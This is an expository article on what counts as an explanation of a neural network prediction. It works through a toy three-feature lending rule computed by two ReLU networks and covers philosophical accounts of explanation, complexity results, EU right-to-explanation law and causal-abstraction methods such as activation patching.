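# What an explanation of a neural network prediction should be: causal chains, logical formulas and the relevance of inputs

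## Neural network predictions and three questions one can ask about them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants. A training procedure adjusts them until the function's outputs on example data come close to the desired ones. Neural networks classify images, score loan applications and produce text. A network's output for a given input is a prediction, and people affected by a prediction or responsible for the network often want to know why the network made it.

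Someone who asks why a neural network made a prediction may want to know how it calculated the output from the input, what rule it follows, or which parts of the input made the difference. Researchers have studied these questions separately, with different definitions and standards of success. Comparing the three requires a basic idea of what a network computes and an example small enough to work through on paper.

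### What a feed-forward network computes

A neural network is built from neurons. Each neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a constant (its weight), adds the products and another constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the sum. This function is often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, ρ(x) = max(x, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron with weights 2 and −1 and bias −1 turns the inputs 3 and 1 into ρ(6 − 1 − 1) = 4, and the inputs 1 and 3 into ρ(2 − 3 − 1) = 0.

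Neurons that work side by side form a layer. In a feed-forward network the numbers travel in one direction only: the first layer receives the input, the second receives the results of the first, and so on to the output. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, give the standard definition. If v₀ is the input, layer i computes

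vᵢ = fᵢ(vᵢ₋₁Wᵢ + bᵢ),

where the matrix Wᵢ holds the weights of the layer, bᵢ holds its biases, and fᵢ is the ReLU in every layer except the last. The layers before the last are the hidden layers, and the numbers that their neurons produce are activations. The ReLU is essential here. A weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum, so without the bend at zero any stack of layers would do no more than a single one.

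The last layer yields the prediction. In a yes-or-no classifier it produces one number, the logit, and the prediction is 1 if the logit is at least zero and 0 otherwise. With more than two classes there is usually one logit per class, and the prediction is the class with the largest logit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a language model as a network that returns a probability distribution over the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), given the tokens so far. Separate software then selects a token from that distribution, so the question "why did the model write this word?" is about both the network's distribution and the software's selection.

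### Input features and internal features

An input feature is one variable of the input, such as a pixel of an image, a column of a table or a token of a text. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) write the input as a list x = (x1, ..., xn), where each entry has its own set of possible values, and treat a classifier as a function that maps each such list to one of finitely many classes. Much of the theory is restricted to input features that are either 0 or 1. Barceló and colleagues adopt this restriction because it keeps the definitions simple and still covers several cases of practical interest.

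An internal feature is a direction or pattern in the network's activations that represents some property of the input, such as a sentence being in French. Internal features generally do not correspond to single neurons. Unlike input features, which come with the data, they have to be found. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare them to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could detect them.

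Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from Jacqueline Harding's work on representation for when a pattern of activations represents a property. First, the pattern must carry information about the property, so that an observer could tell from the activations whether a sentence is French, for example. Second, the network must use that information, so that removing it worsens performance on tasks that depend on it. Third, the pattern must be able to misrepresent. If an experimenter copies the "French" pattern into the activations for an English sentence, the network should become more likely to treat the sentence as French.

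Anyone with access to a neural network can read every weight, repeat every calculation exactly and alter any activation, yet researchers still have to search for explanations of its predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it a paradox that complete knowledge of the parts does not amount to an understanding of the whole.

### A function small enough to check by hand

To show how logic and neural networks are related, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, draw one small function both as a logical circuit and as a ReLU network. It has three binary input features:

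Φ(x1, x2, x3) = (x1 AND x2) OR NOT x3.

The function can represent a toy lending rule in which a bank approves a loan (output 1) if the applicant has a steady income (x1 = 1) and collateral (x2 = 1), or if the loan is not large (x3 = 0). The truth table lists all eight cases.

| x1 | x2 | x3 | x1 AND x2 | NOT x3 | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
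| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The prediction to be explained is the one in the last row, Φ(1, 1, 1) = 1.

Many different networks compute Φ. Here are two of them.

- Network A: h = ρ(x1 + x2 − 1), k = ρ(x3 − h), output 1 − k.
- Network B: g1 = ρ(x3 − x1), g2 = ρ(x3 − x2), output ρ(1 − g1 − g2).

In network A, the neuron h has weights 1, 1 and 0 on the three input features and a bias of −1. The neuron k receives the output of h and also receives x3 directly. A strictly layered version would need another neuron in the first layer to pass x3 along, but that neuron would leave x3 unchanged, since ρ(x3) = x3 when x3 is 0 or 1. So A has two hidden layers and B has one. Neither network needs a final threshold, because both outputs are exactly 0 or 1 on binary inputs.

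For the input (0, 1, 1), the table gives 0. In network A, h = ρ(0 + 1 − 1) = 0, then k = ρ(1 − 0) = 1, and the output is 0. In network B, g1 = ρ(1 − 0) = 1 and g2 = ρ(1 − 1) = 0, so the output is ρ(1 − 1 − 0) = 0. The other rows work the same way. Φ is 0 in exactly the three rows where x3 is 1 and at least one of x1 and x2 is 0. In those rows, k is 1 in network A and at least one of g1 and g2 is 1 in network B. In the other five rows, k, g1 and g2 are all 0.

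Networks A and B agree on the eight binary inputs but not on every input in between. At (0, 0, 0.5), network A gives 0.5 and network B gives 0.

### Three questions about one prediction

Suppose that a network computing Φ receives (1, 1, 1) and outputs 1. Why?

The causal question is how the input produced the network's intermediate values and how those values produced the output. Networks A and B have no hidden neuron in common, so a correct answer for A may be wrong for B, even though both networks give the same output for every binary input.

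The rule question is what general rule the network follows, stated as a logical formula or a short program. The formula Φ came before its networks, but a trained network already has its weights, and nobody has written down a formula for it.

The relevance question is which input features mattered. It concerns how the output depends on x1, x2 and x3 rather than what the hidden neurons do, so the answer is the same for A and B under most definitions of relevance.

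"Mattered" can still mean several things. Barceló and colleagues imagine a journal whose editors let a machine-learning system accept or reject papers, and an author who demands a reason for a rejection. The editors could reply that the paper would have been accepted with a better motivation and two fewer formulas. They could reply that it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, and that the system rejects every such paper. Or they could reply that the system accepts only one in 20 papers that cite nothing from the journal. All three replies could be true of the same rejection. The author would respond differently to each, but would learn nothing from any of them about the system's inner workings.

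### Local and global explanations

A local explanation covers one prediction, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over a whole range of inputs. For example, "Why is Φ(1, 1, 1) equal to 1?" is a local question, and "How does Φ depend on x1?" is a global one. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) makes the distinction exact by specifying what each task starts from. A local task starts from a classifier and one particular input, while a global task starts from the classifier alone, and its result must hold for every input.

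A variable can matter to Φ as a whole without mattering for a particular input. Changing x1 from 0 to 1 in the row (0, 1, 1) changes the output from 0 to 1, so x1 matters to Φ as a whole. But x1 makes no difference for the input (0, 0, 0), because the output is 1 whenever x3 is 0. Wäldchen and colleagues make the same distinction between their own problem, which is about one input, and the older task of feature selection, in which statisticians look for the variables that matter overall.

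*Why this and not that?* (2025) distinguishes two senses of "global". A global explanation can be a conditional rule that explains every input satisfying its condition. For example, "If x3 = 0, the output is 1" covers four of the eight rows of the truth table, but not (1, 1, 1). A global explanation can also be an account of the entire classifier, which the truth table already provides for Φ.

### Which answers a computer can find in reasonable time

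Eight rows are easy to inspect, but each additional binary input feature doubles the size of the table. A small image of 28 by 28 pixels, each black or white, has 784 input features, so its table would have about 10^236 rows. A definition of explanation can therefore be clear but impossible to apply in practice if applying it requires going through the table.

A task is tractable if a computer can do it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the network and its input. For example, the cube of 784 is about 480 million, and a computer can count that high in moments.

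Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no questions into classes by difficulty. Packing a suitcase illustrates the six classes that matter for explanations. Suppose that n yes-or-no details of a trip are uncertain, such as whether it will rain and whether there will be a formal dinner. There are then 2^n possible trips, but checking one suitcase against one fully described trip is quick.

- P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time: does this suitcase meet every need of this one trip?
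- NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time: are there ten items in the house that together meet every need of this one trip?
- coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has such a proof: will this suitcase do for every possible trip, when a single trip on which it fails would settle the matter?
- Σ2P contains the questions whether some choice works against everything that might follow: are there ten items that will do for every possible trip?
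- PP contains the questions whether more than half of a huge number of cases, each easy to check, come out as "yes": will this suitcase do for more than half of the possible trips?
- NP^PP contains the questions that combine a search with such a majority count: are there ten items that will do for more than half of the possible trips?

The superscript class stands for an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any question in that class in a single step. *The Polynomial Hierarchy* (Obiedkov, 2025) uses the same notation to define Σ2P as NP^NP. A problem is hard for a class if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in the class, and it is complete if it also belongs to the class. Counting problems, such as finding how many trips a suitcase is suitable for, have their own class, #P, which is closely related to PP.

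Majority questions are often easier to answer than their complexity class suggests. Wäldchen and colleagues note that one can estimate a proportion by sampling cases at random, and that this fails only when the true proportion is very close to the threshold.

Nobody has proved that any of these classes is harder than P. Most experts believe that P, NP and Σ2P all differ, according to Obiedkov, and Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* explains that whether P equals NP was still an open question in December 2026. Calling a task intractable therefore relies on a widely shared assumption.

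A stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, is now in doubt. It holds that certain problems take exponential time in the worst case. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved it, and that the two researchers who first proposed the hypothesis are helping to organise an independent review. OpenAI's algorithm decides whether a long list of conditions, each on at most three true-or-false variables, can all hold at once. It takes less than exponential time but more than polynomial time, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, has confirmed a slightly weaker time bound, which would still be enough to refute the hypothesis. The definition of "intractable" given above does not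 change, but it is now less safe to infer that a computer must try nearly every possibility to solve an intractable problem.

Hardness also concerns the worst case, and single instances can still be solved with enough effort. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of places, for example, is intractable in general unless P equals NP. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that was later proved to be the shortest. Anyone could check its length, but proving that no shorter trip exists took another fourteen months. The whole computation used the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer.

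## What turns a true statement about a prediction into an explanation

Suppose a network computes the lending rule Φ and approves the application (1, 1, 1). It is true that Φ gives 1 for five of the eight inputs, that neuron k in network A has the value 0, and that the applicant has a steady income and collateral. An applicant who asks why the bank approved the loan would probably accept only the last statement as an explanation, while an engineer looking for a fault might want to know the value of k. Philosophers of science have proposed several tests for distinguishing explanations from other true statements, which give different results for the same prediction.

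### Laws, causes and interventions

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1948 that a scientific explanation is a deductive argument with true premises, at least one of which is a general law. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a law as a statement about all cases that is true, but not by accident. For example, it is a law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure, but a coincidence that every member of some school board is bald. For the loan, the law could be that Φ is 1 whenever x1 and x2 are both 1. This applicant has a steady income and collateral, so the output must be 1. The law follows from the network's weights, so it also holds for applications that nobody has submitted.

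But deducing a statement from a law doesn't always explain it. It is also a law that Φ is 1 for every applicant with a steady income, collateral and a large loan. The approval follows from that law too, but this deduction includes the size of the loan among the grounds for approval, when under Φ a large loan can only count against an applicant. Deduction also works in both directions. Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, uses a standard example. Given the angle of the sun, one can deduce the length of a shadow from the height of a flagpole, or the height of the flagpole from the length of the shadow. Only the first deduction is an explanation, because the pole causes the shadow.

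In *Causal Explanation* (1986), David Lewis argued that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. In network A, the input produced h = 1, which made k = 0, which made the output 1. For Lewis, any part of that chain is explanatory information. So is the choice of training data for a trained network, because the causal history begins before the calculation. Lewis treated how much of the history a particular listener needs as a practical question, separate from the definition, but that question is most of the problem for a network with billions of weights.

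James Woodward's account, published in 2003, is more demanding. Woodward holds that an explanation must answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The account relies on interventions. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value without disturbing the other causes of the outcome. To explain why a variable Y has the value y, one states a generalisation G that relates changes in X to changes in Y, and adds that X has the value x. In the wording that Buijsman quotes, this is an explanation if:

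- the generalisation and the stated facts are at least approximately true;
- according to G, Y is y when an intervention sets X to x;
- G also gives the right value of Y for some other value of X, and that value of Y differs from y.

The law that Φ is 1 whenever x1 and x2 are both 1 fails the last condition because it covers only approvals. A fuller statement meets the condition: for large loans, Φ is 1 if x1 and x2 are both 1, and 0 otherwise. An intervention that removes the collateral changes the output to 0, as this statement implies. The size of the loan does not explain this approval, because setting x3 to 0 in (1, 1, 1) leaves the output at 1.

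### Why a single counterfactual explains little

Buijsman applies Woodward's definition to AI by treating the network as a function b from inputs to outputs. An explanation of the output b(X1) is a generalisation G that matches b(X1) within a chosen margin of error. G must also match b on at least one other input X2 for which b gives a different output. Much of what AI researchers call explanation does not meet this definition.

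Buijsman argues that a counterfactual statement such as "if your income had been €5,000 higher, the bank would have approved the loan" seems explanatory only because the listener fills in a rule about income and borrowing. When no rule comes to mind, the statement is useless. For example, if the Earth had been massive enough, a baseball thrown at a window would have dropped to the ground before reaching it, but nobody would say the window broke because of the Earth's mass. Classifiers also produce such cases, even when the inputs aren't far-fetched. One image classifier labelled a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana, but classified the picture correctly when the shovel was red or blue. The statement "it would have been right with a red shovel" is true but puzzling, whereas a rule such as "mostly yellow pictures are bananas" would explain the mistake, if the classifier follows it.

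Rules can also fail to explain a prediction. LORE, a method that extracts rules for single predictions, can produce the rule that a clerk under 26 with an income of 800 and no car gets no loan. It can also produce a separate counterfactual, that an income above 900 would bring approval. An applicant who earns 850 learns nothing from either. Saliency maps highlight the pixels that most affect a classification, but they don't show how the output depends on those pixels. A decision tree almost always qualifies as an explanation, because its branches lead to different outputs.

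This is a strict use of the word "explanation", and Buijsman accepts that methods can fail the test and still be valuable. If a saliency map for a tank detector highlights the sky, an engineer knows something is wrong without further explanation.

An explanation can pass the test without being good. The full truth table of Φ answers every question about what would happen with a different input, and so would a table listing every possible image with its label. Buijsman argues that good explanations also use suitably abstract variables. Suppose a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet card. "Because the card was red" is a better explanation than "because the card was scarlet", since it also covers cards in other shades of red. "Because something stimulated the pigeon" covers even more cases, including food or an electrical signal to the brain, but it is worse because it brings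 in alternatives that had nothing to do with this peck.

The breadth of an explanation also matters. Buijsman describes a network that recognised a fish called the tench by the fingers in the picture, because anglers like to be photographed holding one. The general explanation is that training rewards any shortcut that works on the training data. This applies to many networks, and it suggests fixing this one by adding pictures of tench without fingers.

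### What the asker knows and what the asker compares

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl defined explanation relative to what a person knows. Roughly, on their 2005 account, an explanation must be something the asker does not already know, and it must be a cause of the outcome in every situation they consider possible where it is true. If a clerk knows the rule Φ and the approval but has not seen the application, "The applicant has a steady income and collateral" explains the approval to that clerk. A colleague who has read the application but does not know the rule learns nothing from that sentence and needs the rule instead.

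Tim Miller's 2019 survey of research in philosophy and psychology added evidence that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and that they expect a few selected causes instead of the whole history. Buijsman turns this contrast into a template in which having one input rather than another explains getting one output rather than another. Whether the explanation is any good depends on which inputs are compared. For Φ, the fact that the input was (1, 1, 1) rather than (1, 0, 1) explains why the output was 1 rather than 0. Comparing (1, 1, 1) with (1, 1, 0) explains nothing, because the output is 1 for both.

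Many tools do not let the user choose the comparison. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods, give each input feature an attribution score, which measures how much it contributed to one prediction. Buijsman notes that such tools often use the model's average output as an unstated point of comparison. An applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her but accepted her neighbour needs a comparison with the neighbour instead.

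Selecting causes is also harder for a network than for everyday events. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) say in *Mechanistic?* that people keep to the causes closest to the outcome because a complete causal explanation would be a burden. In network A the closest cause is k = 0, which is of little use to anyone outside the engineering team. Saphra and Wiegreffe also mention causal abstraction, which simplifies the explanation by using a smaller causal model to represent the network.

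### Explanations that do not cite causes

Miller's survey left out non-causal explanation. Kasirzadeh (2019) argues in *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI* that this omits much of what a person affected by a decision needs. In Kasirzadeh's example, an algorithm rejects Nora, a competent job applicant. Existing methods can identify which of Nora's characteristics caused the rejection or correlated with it. They do not show that the company, worried about the cost of staff turnover, defined a good employee as one who stays a long time and trained the algorithm to predict that. Kasirzadeh counts the mathematical representation of the problem, the statistical assumptions and the quantity that training optimises as explanations in their own right.

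Causal accounts can accommodate part of this. If the company had chosen a different target, the algorithm might have recommended Nora, and that is the kind of fact Woodward wants an explanation to include. There are clearer cases in mathematics. A single neuron with a threshold cannot compute the function that is 1 when exactly one of two binary input features is 1. If an engineer trains such a neuron for a week and it still gets one of the four cases wrong, the explanation is that no weights would get all four right, so more data or training would not have helped.

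Grimsley, in *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and argues that causal explanation fails for deep networks. One argument is that nobody can intervene cleanly on a single neuron, because its value cannot be separated from the values of all the others. This is wrong for a network that runs on a computer. Software can overwrite one activation and recompute everything that follows, which Saphra and Wiegreffe count as an advantage of studying networks rather than brains. Grimsley's other argument, that no human could follow the causal relations among so many neurons, is much stronger. But it shows only that a complete causal account would be unreadable; there could still be causes to report. Grimsley does not think existing non-causal accounts succeed either.

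### Explaining the model and explaining the world

The height of a flagpole normally explains the length of its shadow. Buijsman points out that when a program calculates the height from the shadow, the shadow's length explains the program's output but not the height of the pole. For every model that predicts something about the world, explaining the prediction is likewise different from explaining the thing predicted.

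Suppose a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for its sickest patients, and the machine leaves a small mark on each image. A network trained on these images may learn to use the mark as a sign of pneumonia. "The mark raised the score" would then correctly explain the prediction without describing the patient's lungs. Likewise, "you have no collateral" may explain why a bank's model refused a large loan without showing that the applicant would have failed to repay it. Finding collateral would change the prediction but might not change her ability to repay.

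A correct explanation of a bad model should therefore sound wrong to a doctor or a loan officer, which is useful because it exposes the fault. Asking experts whether an explanation sounds reasonable is a poor test of whether it is true of the model, because they would accept one that mentioned only the lungs and left out the mark.

### Four requirements that pull against each other

Together, these accounts suggest that an explanation of a prediction should be short, true to the model and intelligible to the person who asked, and should answer that person's question. Often no explanation can meet all four requirements.

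An explanation that is true to the model is usually called faithful. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and mechanistically faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's. On binary inputs, the formula Φ is behaviourally faithful to both networks, but a description in terms of h and k is mechanistically faithful only to A.

Making an explanation easier to understand can make it less faithful to the system it explains. Grimsley discusses an experiment by Harrison and colleagues (2017), who recorded people playing the video game Frogger and asked them at intervals to explain their last move. The researchers then trained a network on these comments to explain the moves of a separate game-playing AI. The explanations were quick and sounded human, but they reflected what a person might have said in a similar position, not what had happened inside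 the AI. Harrison and colleagues openly accepted this trade-off. It would be indefensible for a parole or loan decision, because the person affected would be arguing against reasons the system never used.

Brevity and faithfulness also compete, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a formula for the trade. They score an explanation E by

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is the probability of the observed data if E is correct and k(E) measures the complexity of E. An explanation is "hard to vary" if no small edit raises its score. If the logarithm has base 2 and complexity is in bits, an extra clause that costs 10 bits is worth adding only if it makes the data more than 1,024 times as probable.

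An explanation can be short and completely faithful without being intelligible. Network A, for example, can be written in one line as 1 − ρ(x3 − ρ(x1 + x2 − 1)), but few loan applicants could use that formula.

The last requirement is that an explanation fit the question, so no single explanation is best for everyone. A rejected applicant may want to know what to change, a regulator whether the model treats groups differently, and an engineer which neuron to repair. Even engineers who want to know the same thing can reach incompatible answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite two research teams that gave seemingly valid explanations of the same model on the same task but described contradictory mechanisms.

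### What European law requires

A court has had to choose between these requirements. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, called CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as insufficient. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit was very good. The company also told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight. An expert appointed by a Vienna court concluded that CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the intervals within which different data count the same. The Vienna court then asked the EU's highest court what the EU's data-protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires.

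In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of how such an automated decision works and of its result. The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it.

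The Court also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. It left the Vienna court to decide this in the particular case and did not set a general rule. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

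The words "actually applied" require faithfulness, so plausible stories like the Frogger ones would not meet the standard. The rest of the standard concerns brevity and intelligibility. The Court tied the whole standard to people's ability to contest the decision. This is also why a complete causal chain, which an engineer might want, is the wrong answer for CK.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, also lets people demand a clear and meaningful explanation from an organisation that bases a decision on a high-risk AI system. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The ruling in CK's case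 concerned fully automated decisions, but the wording of Article 86 can also cover decisions in which a human takes part. According to an analysis published by AlgoSoc, Article 86 will probably have limited practical effect because it applies only to high-risk systems and overlaps with the GDPR. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) sets out the position of BEUC, a European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86 and wants the explanations it requires to be good enough for people to challenge decisions.

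As of December 2026, the right in Article 86 appears to apply, but the high-risk classification it depends on does not, so whether anyone can enforce the right before the end of 2027 is open to argument. A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), gave 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that date for the Act in general. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The final text from the Council of the European Union (2026) does not change the wording of Article 86, but it postpones to 2 December 2027 the rules that classify systems as high-risk in areas such as employment and access to essential services.

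### Whether explanations help people predict a model

Researchers can test an explanation by showing it to people and asking them what the model will do next. The experiments that Buijsman reviews date from 2009 to 2021, before large language models came into everyday use. They are still informative about rules, counterfactuals and scores because the systems they used were simple enough for researchers to know the right answer.

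In two early studies (Lim and colleagues, 2009; Lim and Dey, 2013), people predicted a system's behaviour most accurately after seeing the decision rules that led to its output, or the rules that explained why it had not given some other output.

Van der Waa and colleagues (2021) compared rules with examples as explanations of a system's advice on insulin doses. Some participants saw two counterfactual cases for each decision, with the most relevant variable highlighted. They were no better than participants given no explanation at identifying the factor behind the advice or predicting what the system would advise. Other participants saw a rule, such as that the system would have advised a normal dose if alcohol intake had been one unit or less. They were significantly better at identifying the factor but no better at predicting the advice.

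Buijsman reads this as support for the view that an explanation needs a generalisation, but it supports that view only partly. The rules were themselves counterfactual statements about single decisions, and they did not improve prediction. Van der Waa and colleagues suspected that their rules were too narrow. That would fit Buijsman's theory, but confirming it would require an experiment with broader rules. The finding also bears on the kind of answer that the Court of Justice suggested for CK. Knowing how different data would have changed one result may be enough for a person to contest it, but may not teach them how the system treats anyone else.

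Chromik and colleagues (2021) found that people who were shown attribution scores for individual predictions generalised from them to the whole model, usually incorrectly. By contrast, participants in a study by Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) struggled to generalise from saliency maps at all.

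## The complete causal account: execution traces and causal models

Every prediction of a neural network has a complete causal explanation, and a computer can print it out. It is the execution trace, the full list of intermediate values that the network computes on one input. For network A and the approved application (1, 1, 1), the trace has three lines:

1. h = ρ(1 + 1 − 1) = 1
2. k = ρ(1 − 1) = 0
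3. output = 1 − 0 = 1

Each line follows by arithmetic from the input and the lines before it, so the trace also proves that network A outputs 1 for this application. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such a trace the "straightforward explanation". It exists for every network and input, but they think it is usually neither concise nor illuminating.

### Why a complete trace explains so little

A language model with a billion weights performs roughly a billion multiplications for each token it processes. Someone reading one multiplication per second would need more than 30 years to finish the trace for a single token.

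The reader would also have learned little by the end of the trace. Ayonrinde and Jaburi link understanding to compression. On their account, people understand a set of observations when they find regularities that allow a shorter description. A trace is as long as the calculation it records, so it does not provide a shorter description.

A trace also does not generalise. The three values for (1, 1, 1) do not determine what network A would output for (1, 0, 1), so they fail Woodward's requirement that an explanation cover at least one case with a different outcome. Adding all the weights to the trace would meet that requirement, since anyone could calculate the output for any other input, but the explanation would then be the network itself.

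A further problem is that the variables are single neurons, which seldom have a clear meaning in a large trained network. In network A, h happens to have one because it is 1 when the applicant has both a steady income and collateral. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it and the physical implementation of that algorithm. A trace describes the implementation, but people who ask how a network reached its output usually want the algorithm.

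### Interventions and activation patching

A trace lists the values that occurred but doesn't show which of them affected the output. An experimenter can find out by intervening on a value. In network A, h is 1 for both (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0). Setting h to 0 for (1, 1, 1) gives k = ρ(1 − 0) = 1 and changes the output to 0, so the approval depended on h. For (1, 1, 0), the same intervention gives k = ρ(0 − 0) = 0 and leaves the output at 1, so the approval did not depend on h.

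Arbitrary values can put a network into a state that no input produces. For example, setting h to 0.5 for (1, 1, 1) gives an output of 0.5, which is neither an approval nor a refusal. Researchers therefore often use a value the network computes on another input, a technique called activation patching. They run the network on a source input and record an activation. Then they run it on a base input, replace the same activation with the recorded value and complete the run.

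*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) places activation patching in a line of work that includes a 2020 study by Jesse Vig and colleagues, who traced gender bias through the layers of language models. A related method, causal scrubbing, tests a hypothesis about how the network works. It replaces activations with others that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right, and checks whether the network's behaviour stays the same.

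### Causal abstraction

Patching can show that h matters, but a claim about what h represents needs a stronger test, such as causal abstraction. The researcher writes a small causal model, a set of variables with a rule for computing each from the others, and matches its variables to parts of the network. The match is good if interventions on the small model and the corresponding interventions on the network have the same effects.

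For network A, the small model needs only one intermediate variable:

a = x1 AND x2, output = a OR NOT x3.

The hypothesis is that h stands for a. The base is (1, 1, 1) and the source is (0, 1, 1). In network A, h is ρ(0 + 1 − 1) = 0 for the source. Copying this 0 into the run on the base gives k = ρ(1 − 0) = 1 and an output of 0. In the small model, a is 0 for the source. Copying it into the run on the base gives 0 OR NOT 1, which is also 0, so the hypothesis passes this test.

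This kind of experiment is called an interchange intervention. There are 64 of them for h, one for each pairing of the eight possible bases with the eight possible sources, and network A agrees with the small model on all of them. But only 12 of the 64 change the output. For example, when x3 is 0, the loan is approved whatever value h receives. A hypothesis tested mostly on cases where the output doesn't change would score well, but the score would be weak evidence for it.

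The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interchange interventions on which the network and the small model give the same output. It is 100% for the hypothesis about h. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed this measure for neural networks, building on a general theory of abstraction that Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern published in 2019.

Beckers and Halpern's definition has two parts. First, an alignment divides the network's variables into separate groups, one for each variable of the small model and one for leftovers. Each group except the leftovers has a function that translates its activations into values of the matching variable. In network A, the group for a contains only h, and k is a leftover. Second, intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then making the matching intervention on the small model. *When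 Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that the alignment is needed because exact agreement between two models under interventions does not by itself show where in the network each variable of the small model is located.

The full definition covers interventions that set a variable to any value. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) defines a weaker version, interchange abstraction, that covers only values the variable takes on other inputs. Most experiments test this weaker version. This avoids states such as h = 0.5, but it also leaves the network's behaviour in them untested.

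### The same function with a different causal account

Network B computes the same function with hidden neurons g1 = ρ(x3 − x1) and g2 = ρ(x3 − x2). Does any part of that hidden layer represent x1 AND x2?

No function of the hidden layer's values can compute x1 AND x2. For (1, 1, 0), g1 and g2 are both ρ(0 − 1) = 0, and for (0, 0, 0), they are both ρ(0 − 0) = 0. The hidden layer is identical in the two cases, but x1 AND x2 is 1 in the first and 0 in the second.

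Patching reveals the difference. In the table, the base is always (1, 1, 1). The source supplies the value of h in network A, and the values of g1 and g2 together in network B.

| Source | Small model with a = x1 AND x2 | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Over all 64 pairs of base and source, network B agrees with the small model on 40, an interchange intervention accuracy of 62.5%.

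In network B, the neuron g1 is 1 when the loan is large and the applicant has no steady income, and g2 is 1 when the loan is large and there is no collateral. The network refuses the loan if either neuron is 1 and approves it otherwise. This causal account doesn't apply to network A, because A's hidden neurons have the same values for (1, 0, 1) as for (0, 1, 1), so their values don't indicate whether steady income or collateral is missing.

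The difference affects how an engineer can change the rule. Suppose the bank stops asking for collateral, so that the rule becomes x1 OR NOT x3. In network B, the engineer can make this change by fixing g2 at 0. In network A, no fixed value of h or k gives the new rule, so the engineer has to change the weights of h.

### The argument for aiming at causal accounts

Someone who wants to repair a network or predict its behavior on unfamiliar inputs therefore needs more than a description of its outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that explanations based only on inputs and outputs are inherently weak because there are too many possible inputs to list. Such an explanation must either leave out large parts of the input space or group many inputs together, and in both cases it may fail on inputs unlike those already examined. The formula Φ, for example, does not cover values between 0 and 1, where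 networks A and B can disagree.

They prefer mechanistic faithfulness as the standard, and they assess it layer by layer over a stated range of inputs. The range matters even for the toy example. If every loan is large, g1 and g2 are both 0 exactly when x1 and x2 are both 1, so on those four inputs the hidden layer of network B does carry x1 AND x2.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that each trained network contains a unique ideal explanation for researchers to find. They adapt the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that the success of physics would be a miracle if its theories were not roughly true. They argue that a network could hardly predict new data so well unless its internal structure corresponded to something in the world. By the same reasoning, they claim, an explanation that correctly predicts the activations at every layer is probably close to the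 network's real mechanism, because its success would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence.

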